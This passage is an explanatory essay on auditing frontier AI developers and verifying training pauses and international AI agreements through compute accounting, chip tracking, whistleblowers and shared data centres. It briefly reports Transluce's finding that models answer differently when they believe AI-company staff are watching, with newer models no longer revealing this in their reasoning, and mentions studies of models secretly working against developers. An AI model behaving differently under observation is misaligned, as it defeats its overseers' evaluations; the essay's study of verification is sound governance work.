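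Scholl warns that approved auditors can still compete by being lenient, as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies had government approval, but banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their loans. If one agency refused to give a bundle of loans the top rating, the bank could go to another. This is a strong argument against accreditation if companies choose their own auditors, but a weaker one if someone else assigns them.

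The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. In 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, it found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. It tends to pick risky audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Inspections seem to make auditors more careful. Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors in countries that allowed the board's inspections with auditors in countries that blocked them. The auditors who could be inspected were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls.

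An AI inspectorate could work similarly, by giving a second team the same access and comparing its conclusions with the original audit. But the inspectors would also need oversight. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, obtained secret lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, partly through staff it had hired from the board, and paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to another agency, but the provision was removed in the Senate.

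### What industry, officials and critics want

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, argues in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it, because a company's own staff know its systems best. That is true, since an outside team can't supervise every training run. But the Forum also wants outsiders to supply expertise that developers lack. If a firm helps Birch design a biology test and later confirms that the test is sound, it is checking its own work, as Andersen did.

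Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposes a private regulator for frontier AI. Industry would fund it and have seats on its board alongside independent directors, and a federal agency would supervise it. Established audit firms would check each year whether developers had followed their own safety frameworks, and later whether they met common standards.

Google's safeguards for companies could weaken these audits. Auditors would work from a fixed set of documents, so they would have little chance of finding the preview that Birch left off its list of releases. The regulator would receive the final reports in confidence, so customers could not tell a good audit from a bad one. Companies could also respond to problems before the auditor finished the report, which would encourage quick repairs. The report should still record what was wrong, or nobody could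 judge whether the repair was enough. Tech Policy Press's *Google’s AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* also objects that Google is helping to decide which harms count as AI problems.

The White House has been less specific. Scott Kupor, vice chair of its AI task force, suggested in October that auditors could report to company boards while government officials kept the power to verify compliance and enforce the law, according to MeriTalk. Reporting to independent directors instead of managers would copy one of the post-Enron reforms. But directors answer to shareholders, who may want a release to go ahead. The government check matters most when the board sides with management, but none of the deadlines that the companies accepted in December covers it.

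Desai mainly criticizes the Accord for not defining "independent". A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring a business partner to audit it. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of audit quality. Schellman would benefit from such rules, but anyone who reads the Accord can see that the definition is missing.

### Who had been hired by early December 2026

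Anthropic announced in October that six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can remove narrow categories of information, and METR can publicly object to a removal. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on biological and chemical weapons, has less access and needs approval to publish.

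METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. This removes one conflict of interest, but METR still needs the companies' permission to do its work. The same article reports that Faculty, another of Anthropic's evaluators, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, and that Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic requires its evaluators to be truly independent, with no shares in the company and no financial dependence on it. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic makes that condition hard for Faculty to meet.

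OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction could keep out testimony about things that aren't documented, although Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

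Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than auditing. ITPro reports that it will help find faults in models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This work may well make the models safer, but Goodfire would be a poor choice to judge later whether the training went well.

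### Too few auditors for fast-moving models

At the end of 2025, specialised nonprofits and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating frontier AI. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team. Few organisations could assemble such a team. Large accounting firms know how to examine records and controls, and the nonprofits know how models behave, so joint teams are the most likely way to expand auditing quickly.

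Secrecy makes the shortage worse. According to Reuters, the companies have discussed barring evaluators from working inside more than one laboratory at a time. METR already keeps its team at Anthropic separate from its other researchers, who can't see the team's work. Such rules protect secrets, but they also stop auditors from comparing companies directly and require a separate team for each company.

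Working inside a company for months can also make auditors reluctant to criticise it. Chiodo warns that auditors will make friends with the staff, and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the government, yet a review that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned after the 2008 crisis found that its supervisors had deferred too much to the banks.

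Audit methods are also falling behind the models. In August 2026 Transluce reported that frontier models gave slightly different answers depending on whom they believed they were talking to. They tended to be more cautious with staff of AI companies. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones did not, which makes the effect harder to detect. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that the field doesn't really know how to solve this. Adding more auditors would not solve it, because a model could answer them differently too.

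Some audit services are adapting to how quickly AI changes. The American accountants' institute and the AI Underwriting Company jointly offer a standard review of a company's controls combined with quarterly tests of its AI agents. Quarterly tests are better than annual ones, but a developer can replace a model several times between tests.

### Liability and legal protection

A company may sue an auditor over a critical report that lowers the company's share price, and people who relied on a favourable report may sue the auditor after an accident. Suppose an auditor charges $600,000 to examine a model, and there is a one-in-1,000 chance that a court will order it to pay $1 billion. The expected cost is $1 million, more than the fee. A sensible auditor would decline, even though the most dangerous models most need an audit.

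One remedy is a safe harbour, a law that protects auditors from some lawsuits if they act in good faith and follow accepted methods. It could also stop developers from suspending researchers' accounts for testing a model's safeguards, even if the terms of service forbid it. The protection should not cover auditors who are reckless or misuse secrets, because fear of a lawsuit is one of the few pressures on an auditor to be thorough. It should also leave the developer liable, or people harmed by a model might have nobody to sue.

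Protecting developers from liability is more dangerous. Scholl criticises a plan by the nonprofit Fathom to give developers partial protection if they opt in to certification by a licensed private body. A certificate from a lenient auditor would then help a company in court as well as with customers, so the company would gain even more from choosing its own auditor.

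## Finding models and training runs that were never declared

Even a fully independent auditor starts from the models and records that a company presents, and these are little help in checking a promise not to do something. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its safety work by January. Until the run starts, an auditor has no file to hash and no test to repeat.

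Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pause had happened. Nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to go ahead. In June, Anthropic had suggested a way for the world to slow or pause AI development. It said the leading laboratories would need a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

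### What could show that a run did not start

Outsiders have some evidence for the delay. Before its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model to better protect its weights from theft (NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*). Tech Trenches treats this as the same delay, which seems likely. Because a false statement to investors carries legal risk, it believes that Anthropic did postpone something. That is a good reason, but a filing from October can't show whether a run began in December.

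Anthropic also says that during the delay it is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. An outsider could confirm some of this by talking to staff. But a company could move 100 people and still start the run with its remaining staff, and restricted access to the cluster would make the run easier to hide.

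Evaluators working inside the company could find out more. When Amodei first proposed embedded evaluators in September, he said they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the training practices it claims (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). METR had begun a separate review of Anthropic in August. Its researchers saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks.

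A similar team could check the delay by reading the schedule that assigns chips to jobs, comparing it with electricity bills, and asking the pretraining staff what they had been working on. But readers would still have to trust the team. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the laboratories limit evaluators' access to protect their intellectual property. The plans for the next training run are probably among the most valuable intellectual property they have.

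Anthropic could also keep its promise exactly and still improve its models without a new pretraining run. On 4 December its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, published figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss.

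Anthropic made another promise that is even harder to check. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though it may use it immediately for safety and security research. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which research falls into each category and has not said whether anyone will check that it keeps to the 14-day limit. An inspector would need a log of every job that used the model and would have to judge what each job was for.

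Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that slowdowns should be predictable and verifiable across all the leading companies, not decided case by case. Verifying a slowdown requires a method that works even when a company hides a model or training run.

### Four claims an inspector has to establish

Baker and colleagues worked out such a method in a July 2025 working paper for RAND, an American research institute. They consider rules on AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. To conclude that nobody has broken such a rule, an inspector has to establish four claims:

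1. The work that a party declared took place as described.
2. That work complied with the rules.
3. The party's known data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. The party has no hidden data centres, or scattered collections of chips, that together could do large-scale work.

Re-running samples of declared work supports the first claim, and evaluations support the second. Neither method can reveal a secret run, because the developer would not submit it for checking. Anthropic's delay depends on the third and fourth claims.

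A cheat will look for the claim that inspectors check least well. Suppose inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a false declaration, a 90% chance of catching secret work in a known data centre, and a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre. A sensible cheat will build a hidden data centre, so the whole system has only a 20% chance of catching it. Raising the 95% to 99% would not improve that chance. The system's chance of catching a cheat is therefore that of its weakest check, unless the cheat divides the work among several places, with too little in each to attract attention.

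### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six ways of gathering evidence, which they call layers. They designed each layer to cover all four claims by itself, so that an agreement could survive if one or two layers failed.

| Layer | How it could expose undeclared work | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of what they ran, or stop working without a licence | Designs that have withstood expert attack, adopted in leading chips, and a way to recognise disguised code and weights |
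| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips, and inspectors look for traffic that the declared work does not explain | A reliable way to analyse the traffic, and taps for the fastest connections, which would require redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare the chips' activity with the declared work | Better estimates of how efficiently a job can run, tests for code written to fool a re-run, and tamper-proof enclosures |
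| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report a violation | Contact with inspectors that the employer can't block, and evidence that the programmes work against a small, loyal team |
| Staff interviews | Employees contradict each other or the declarations | Evidence that well-prepared liars would give themselves away |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages or hacking reveal the work | A way for other countries to check the findings |

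Chips that keep their own records could give the most precise evidence, but their flaws often cannot be repaired after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Inspectors could add sensors and some kinds of tap to chips already in use, though precise measurements might need one device per chip, or millions in total. The layers that rely on people need little new technology, but it is much less clear how well they would work against a determined government.

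The layers also protect each other. To defeat the security features in a chip, a government might have to change the chip's design. An interviewee with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people at the manufacturer would normally know about such a change. Any of them could tell an inspector about it.

### Physical access in place of new technology

Scher and Thiergart found that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, but that parties who let inspectors into their buildings could often do without the missing technology. For example, engineers would like chips to prove their location by replying to servers around the world, with the delay in each reply showing roughly how far away the chip is. Anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location. Inspectors could instead start now by visiting the data centre, counting the chips and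 installing cameras to make sure none are removed.

They could also limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry text to and from users but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange in a big training run. Inspectors would have to examine and guard the cables but would not need to read any code. This approach would work well for a company that had promised to serve its existing models and train nothing large, but not for one still allowed some large training runs.

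Access to known data centres does not reveal hidden ones, so Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret facilities. Developers are also learning to spread a training run over many sites, so there may be no single large building to find.

Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors check random samples of chips, from manufacture to destruction. Suppose a country has a register of 100,000 chips and has secretly diverted 5,000 of them. If inspectors ask to see 60 chips chosen at random, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The country could show them a substitute with a copied serial number, so each chip needs an identity that is hard to forge. The method also can't find chips that never entered the register, so inspectors would have to watch the factories and trace chips sold before the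 agreement.

### Accounting for 100,000 chips

Inspectors can check known data centres with compute accounting, which compares the work the chips could have done with the work their owner declared. Suppose Birch has 100,000 chips and promises not to start any large training runs for 90 days. Each chip can do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the chips could do 100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7,776,000, or about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

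Birch declares that it spent this capacity on answering customers, fine-tuning and small experiments. The inspectors confirm samples of the work and add up the operations it used. If their total could be wrong by 3%, Birch could have hidden about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, the output of 3,000 chips for the whole period. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would have taken 32% of the capacity, so Birch could not have hidden it within that margin of error.

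An error as small as 3% would be hard to achieve, because nobody can easily tell from outside how much of its capacity a chip is using. Depending on the job and the software, a chip may do from less than 1% to about 90% of the operations it could in theory. Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to deal with this.

Inspectors could count the hours the chips were active and assume that the declared work ran efficiently. Suppose they assume that Birch's chips run at 40% of their theoretical maximum speed. If Birch's engineers have quietly reached 41.2%, they finish the declared work early and have 3% of the time left for something else. The inspectors could assume 45% to be safe, but then an honest company that achieved only 40% would be unable to explain 11% of its chips' time. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could give honest companies technical help to reach the assumed efficiency,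 possibly for a fee, since the help would lower the companies' costs.

Inspectors could instead measure the chips' power use and convert it into operations. The conversion depends on the type of calculation, the temperature and the wear on the chips. When Meta trained Llama 3, the speed of training varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. Training software also often repeats a calculation because that is faster than fetching the stored result. Inspectors can't tell from power readings whether a calculation is a repeat or new work, so Birch could run a secret job and claim that its software was repeating calculations.

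The remaining option is to compare the detailed pattern of power use or data traffic with the pattern that the declared job should produce. This could catch a hidden job that the other two methods missed. However, Birch might do the declared job on fewer chips while imitating the expected pattern. Baker and colleagues leave open whether that is possible.

They expect accounting from outside the chips to work best when a fairly large error is acceptable, probably in the early years of an agreement. How long that period lasts depends on how quickly developers learn to train the same model with less computing power.

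### When the same result takes a sixth of the computing power

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that gains in algorithmic efficiency reduce the computing power needed for a given result about sixfold each year. According to Epoch AI, researchers make such estimates by combining the trend in models' capabilities with data on the computing power used to train them, then estimating statistically how much of the improvement came from better software.

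The table applies that rate to a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today, using Birch's chips.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed for 90 days | Share of Birch's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 32% |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 | 5.4% |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 890 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 | 0.15% |

A 3% error becomes large enough to hide the run after about 16 months, and after two years it could hide three such runs. Inspectors could then no longer rule out a hidden run, even if their work were as good as before.

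The rate is an average from past models and may not continue. A secret team would also have to know the latest methods, which companies guard closely. By the time Birch could hide the run, the result would be about 16 months old, and openly declared models would probably be far ahead of it. That delay helps if the agreement is meant to stop Birch from gaining a lead, but does little to keep anyone from building a model that can help make a biological weapon. Such a model would be as dangerous then as it is today, unless defences had improved.

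Operation counts are already a poor guide to which models matter. Kaplan said, according to IT之家, that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer. New York's law uses 10²⁶ as its threshold, and a rule that applied only above that number could miss most of a leading developer's new models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 also used less computing power for pretraining than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Transformer partly attributed this to a shortage of chips, and reported in 2025 that researchers at Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to be larger again. The biggest runs may therefore keep growing, even as developers learn to make capable models with less computing power.

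OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies compare models by pretraining loss and use it to set common safety standards. This measure would reflect efficiency gains, because a better method lowers the loss even if the number of operations stays the same. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that pretraining loss doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining, and that scores are hard to compare because companies split text into units differently and train on different data. Kaplan's figures support the first objection. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the capability index and GPT-4.5 scored 137, yet GPT-4.5 had the lower loss, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

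Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors inside the companies. These would probably give a better picture of a declared model than its operation count does. But inspectors can't test a model or measure its loss until they know it exists. They can count chips and measure electricity use without knowing about the model, so computing power remains useful for finding undeclared runs even though it is a poor measure of danger.

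### Lower thresholds and tighter accounting

The parties could lower the threshold as methods improve. To keep covering runs that achieve the same result, they would have to divide it by six each year, and in two years it would apply to a run on about 890 of Birch's chips. That is less than a tenth of the number satellites can reliably find in one place. Inspectors would also have to visit many more companies and universities, most of them doing nothing dangerous. Baker and colleagues limited their framework to thousands of chips partly to avoid such intrusion, so a threshold this low would fall outside it.

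More precise accounting would help for a while. To rule out the same run after two years, inspectors would have to reduce their error from 3% to below 0.9%, which is less than the daily variation Meta observed. They might manage this with a meter on every chip and corrections for temperature. A year later, their error would need to be below 0.15%. Secure records from the chips might be that precise, but they require the hardware that engineers can't yet protect from its owners.

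Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can prevent a fixed level of capability forever. They think verification can monitor the most advanced models, so that governments have time to understand new dangers and prepare defences before many others can build equally capable models. If governments needed more time, they could limit chip production or restrict the large experiments developers use to find more efficient methods. Both would be costly, and a ban on experiments would mean having to look for secret experiments as well.

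### People who would know

A secret training run also needs people, who could report it even if its operation count were lowered or its power use disguised. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Engineers who built the model would know about a violation, and the technicians who maintained the chips and the accountants who paid for them might too. In 2023, whistleblower tips contributed to roughly $2 billion or more in fines by the SEC, the American financial regulator.

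If each person who knows about a secret run has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 94% when 287 people know and 18% when only 20 know. The real chance for the group of 20 may be lower still, because a government would choose them for their loyalty and watch them closely.

Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to make reporting easier:

- **Regular visits:** The company sends relevant employees to an office that the inspectors control. Every visit lasts equally long, so the employer can't tell who reported something.
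- **Access to the declarations:** Each employee can read the company's statements about their own work. An engineer who has never heard of a secret run might still notice that the declared number of chips is wrong.
- **Rewards:** Inspectors pay only for reports that they can confirm independently, which discourages false accusations.

The company and the inspectors would agree before each visit on which questions inspectors may ask, so that the visits didn't become a way to collect trade secrets. Interviews could follow the same rules, and might also catch people who never intended to report anything, if their accounts of the same month didn't match.

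The quickest way to check Anthropic's delay is probably for inspectors to ask everyone on the pretraining team, separately, what they have worked on since November. Those who answer would need protection, since former colleagues of the employees OpenAI dismissed in October were reportedly afraid to speak.

The method will weaken if AI takes over more of the work. Tech Trenches reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. A secret run may soon need far fewer engineers, though people would probably still have to build and maintain the data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator could remove that training, but one more person would then know about the violation.

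## Verification between rival states without giving away secrets

California can take OpenAI to court if it suspects the company of withholding incidents. But if the United States or China suspected the other of hiding a training run, no court could force the accused government to open its records. The accuser could only protest, retaliate or leave the agreement. Each government would also assume that some of the other's inspectors were spies.

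An article in War on the Rocks, an American magazine on defence, considers what rival states might still agree to. In its main example, each side declares any training run above an agreed size before starting it. Neither side has to slow down, but each knows roughly what the other is building. Such a deal makes sense only if both governments doubt that a small lead could become permanent. A government that expected to win outright would gain from surprise, and better inspection methods would not persuade it to take part.

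### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. According to War on the Rocks, neither number came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language.

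An expert could have calculated how likely each number of visits was to expose cheating. Suppose there are 50 unexplained tremors in a year, ten of them secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test. The probability that three visits find at least one test is 1 − (40/50 × 39/49 × 38/48), or about 50%. Seven visits raise this to about 81%.

Whether 50% is enough to deter cheating depends on the gain from cheating and the loss from being caught. If the loss is twice the gain, three visits are enough. If the gain is three times the loss, seven are needed. Nobody could measure what secret tests were worth to the Soviet Union, or how much a foreign officer might learn on each visit, so each government had to decide how much doubt to accept.

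The two sides never agreed on a number of inspections, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors on the ground. Negotiators of an AI agreement would face similar choices, such as how many logged answers to re-run and how large an error to accept in compute accounting.

### Who would do the inspecting

States have four main options.

| Arrangement | Precedent | What the inspectors check | Main weakness between rivals |
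|---|---|---|---|
| States inspect each other | American and Soviet missile inspections | The other side's sites and equipment | Inspectors work for a rival, so their visits look like spying and their findings look political |
| A new treaty body | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Sites in every member state | It has to find scarce experts and earn both sides' trust |
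| An existing body | The IAEA, founded 11 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it more work | The same, with experienced inspectors | Its experience is in another field |
| Certification of national regulators | Civil aviation | Whether each country's regulator supervises its companies properly | A regulator may help its own government to cheat |

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied whom past negotiators had chosen as inspectors. Their database, from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. In treaties among many states, an international body carried out the inspections 47.4% of the time, about ten times as often as in two-party treaties.

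One reason is that two governments can arrange to visit each other, but a treaty with 100 members would need arrangements between 4,950 pairs. Countries also find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. These figures show what negotiators chose, but they don't show which inspectors caught more violations.

International inspectors also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. States checking a single rival relied more on their own satellites and listening equipment. The database contains ten clauses that forbid interfering with such equipment and seven that forbid hiding things from it, all in two-party treaties. An AI agreement could similarly forbid disguising data centres or their power lines.

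Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members needs a new organisation to continuously monitor data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing. Unusual readings would trigger an inspection automatically, because states have rarely dared to demand one when the suspect has a powerful ally. This would help with a smaller country, but it could not make the United States or China let inspectors in.

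Staffing an AI inspectorate would also be difficult. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The inspectorate would have to keep rewriting its procedures as well, whereas the OPCW can still use procedures from 1997 because chemical weapons have hardly changed since.

### Certifying regulators, as in aviation

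*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes that an international body certify countries instead of companies. The proposal is partly modeled on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that audits whether each country's aviation authority supervises airlines to a shared standard, rather than inspecting the airlines itself. Other countries can act when an authority falls short. From 2021 to 2023, for example, Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States because American officials had found that Mexico's regulator did not meet ICAO standards. Under the AI proposal, certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them AI chips.

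Certification protects secrets well, since foreign inspectors see a regulator's procedures rather than a company's weights. However, it assumes that the regulator wants to catch violations. That assumption is reasonable in aviation, because no government wants its own airliners to crash, but a government secretly training a banned model would tell its regulator to ignore the violation. Trager and colleagues limited their proposal to civilian AI, where this is less likely.

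Neither China nor the United States has a regulator that would be easy to certify. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but their binding rules depend on whether a company offers an AI service to the public in mainland China, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. A model that a laboratory or army kept for itself could fall outside those rules. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models under voluntary agreements and has no power over their release, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

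At a forum in Hong Kong in early December 2026, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports. He and other Chinese experts there opposed the American companies' calls to slow down (DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports the discussion). They were not speaking for the government, but their comments suggest that Beijing might accept shared safety rules more readily than a pause.

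### Instruments with a fixed resolution

The host state can limit what inspectors' instruments record. Under the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, members could photograph one another's territory from unarmed aircraft. The treaty limited the cameras to a resolution of about 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a lorry but not to study the tank's equipment. As Bucknall and colleagues describe, the host could inspect the aircraft before take-off to confirm that it carried only the agreed sensors, or supply its own aircraft for the flight.

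A power meter could work in a similar way. In simulations by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, two readings a second were enough to detect the rhythm of an undisguised training run. The parties could fix the meter at that rate, because more frequent readings might reveal more about the work, and the host could inspect the meter before installation.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests adding tamper-detecting power meters and bandwidth monitors to existing data centres. These could report how much energy chips used and how they communicated without revealing the content of their calculations. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, sketches a whole system that engineers could fit to existing data centres, and asks specialists to point out its mistakes.

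Limiting verification instruments doesn't preserve an agreement once a party wants to leave. The United States withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty in 2020 after accusing Russia of restricting flights, and Russia withdrew in 2021.

### A data centre that neither side controls

A meter can show that a training run took place, but not whether the model passed an agreed safety test. Checking that requires running the test on the secret model. Trusted execution environments can already protect less sensitive work on a limited scale, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, but the UN board warns that they are probably not secure against every attack a state could mount.

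Harack and colleagues and the UN board therefore both consider a data centre that the rivals would secure together. A test there could work like this:

1. Both governments examine the building and the machines, and their guards watch the site together.
2. Both read the test program and agree on exactly what it may report.
3. The country under inspection delivers its model in encrypted form, and both sides confirm that the hash matches the declared model.
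4. The centre runs the test and releases only the agreed result.
5. Both sides watch the centre erase everything else.

Harack and colleagues propose combining the shared centre with simple recording devices in ordinary data centres. These devices could supply the shared centre with samples of real work to check. Without such samples, a country could bring a harmless model to the centre and use a different one at home.

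Inspectors learn very little from each test result. A pass or fail is one bit, and an exact score on a 200-question test is less than eight. A model with 500 billion weights takes up eight trillion bits, so nobody could copy it this way. But a hostile test program could base its pass or fail on one bit of some other secret in the files, and 256 such tests would reveal 256 bits, enough for an encryption key. The parties therefore need to limit the number of tests as well as read the test program's code. They also need to fix when each result comes out, because a program could send a signal by finishing early or late.

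Secret test questions would weaken this protection because the host could not check them. If the centre were on one party's territory, that party might seize it with the other's model inside, so a third country would probably be a more acceptable location.

### When better monitoring reveals more

War on the Rocks argues that solving one verification problem can worsen another. Better analysis helps inspectors detect a banned training run, but it also helps them learn things the agreement does not entitle them to know. A year of innocent-looking compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and gaps in chip use might show how reliable its chips are. Combined with satellite photographs, job advertisements and published research, the reports might reveal when the next model is due. A government also has to consider what future AI systems could extract from data inspectors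 store today.

If a state shares less to protect its secrets, its rival has more doubts about its compliance, and opponents of the agreement in the rival state can use those doubts to demand more inspections. Political scientists have found the same tension in arms control generally. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control agreements are rare partly because access good enough to prove compliance can also expose weaknesses an enemy could exploit in a war.

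How hard it is to verify compliance without exposing secrets depends on the technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos, which are easy to recognise and stand apart from civilian life, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Data centres fall in between because they are large and visible, but the same chips may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the army.

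The article proposes a design requirement it calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to confirm what the system collected, kept and passed on. For example, a device inside a data centre could analyse the raw data there and send out one word a week, "compliant" or "unexplained". That is at most 52 bits a year, far too few to describe a laboratory's schedule in any detail.

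Less frequent reports would reveal even less, but they would arrive later. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29 days on all of Birch's 100,000 chips, so a monthly report could arrive after the run had finished. A weekly report would leave about three weeks to respond. An "unexplained" result would also lead to questions and perhaps a visit, which would reveal more than the report did.

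Filtering therefore doesn't eliminate the trade-off, and according to the article, nobody knows whether it would work against a determined state. But the objection applies much more strongly to inspectors who take raw data home than to a device that returns a few fixed answers.

### Which agreements could be verified

The strength of the objection depends on what the parties have promised. Harack and colleagues rated six examples of possible agreements in July 2025.

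| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | Verifiable after five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in AI computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
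| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

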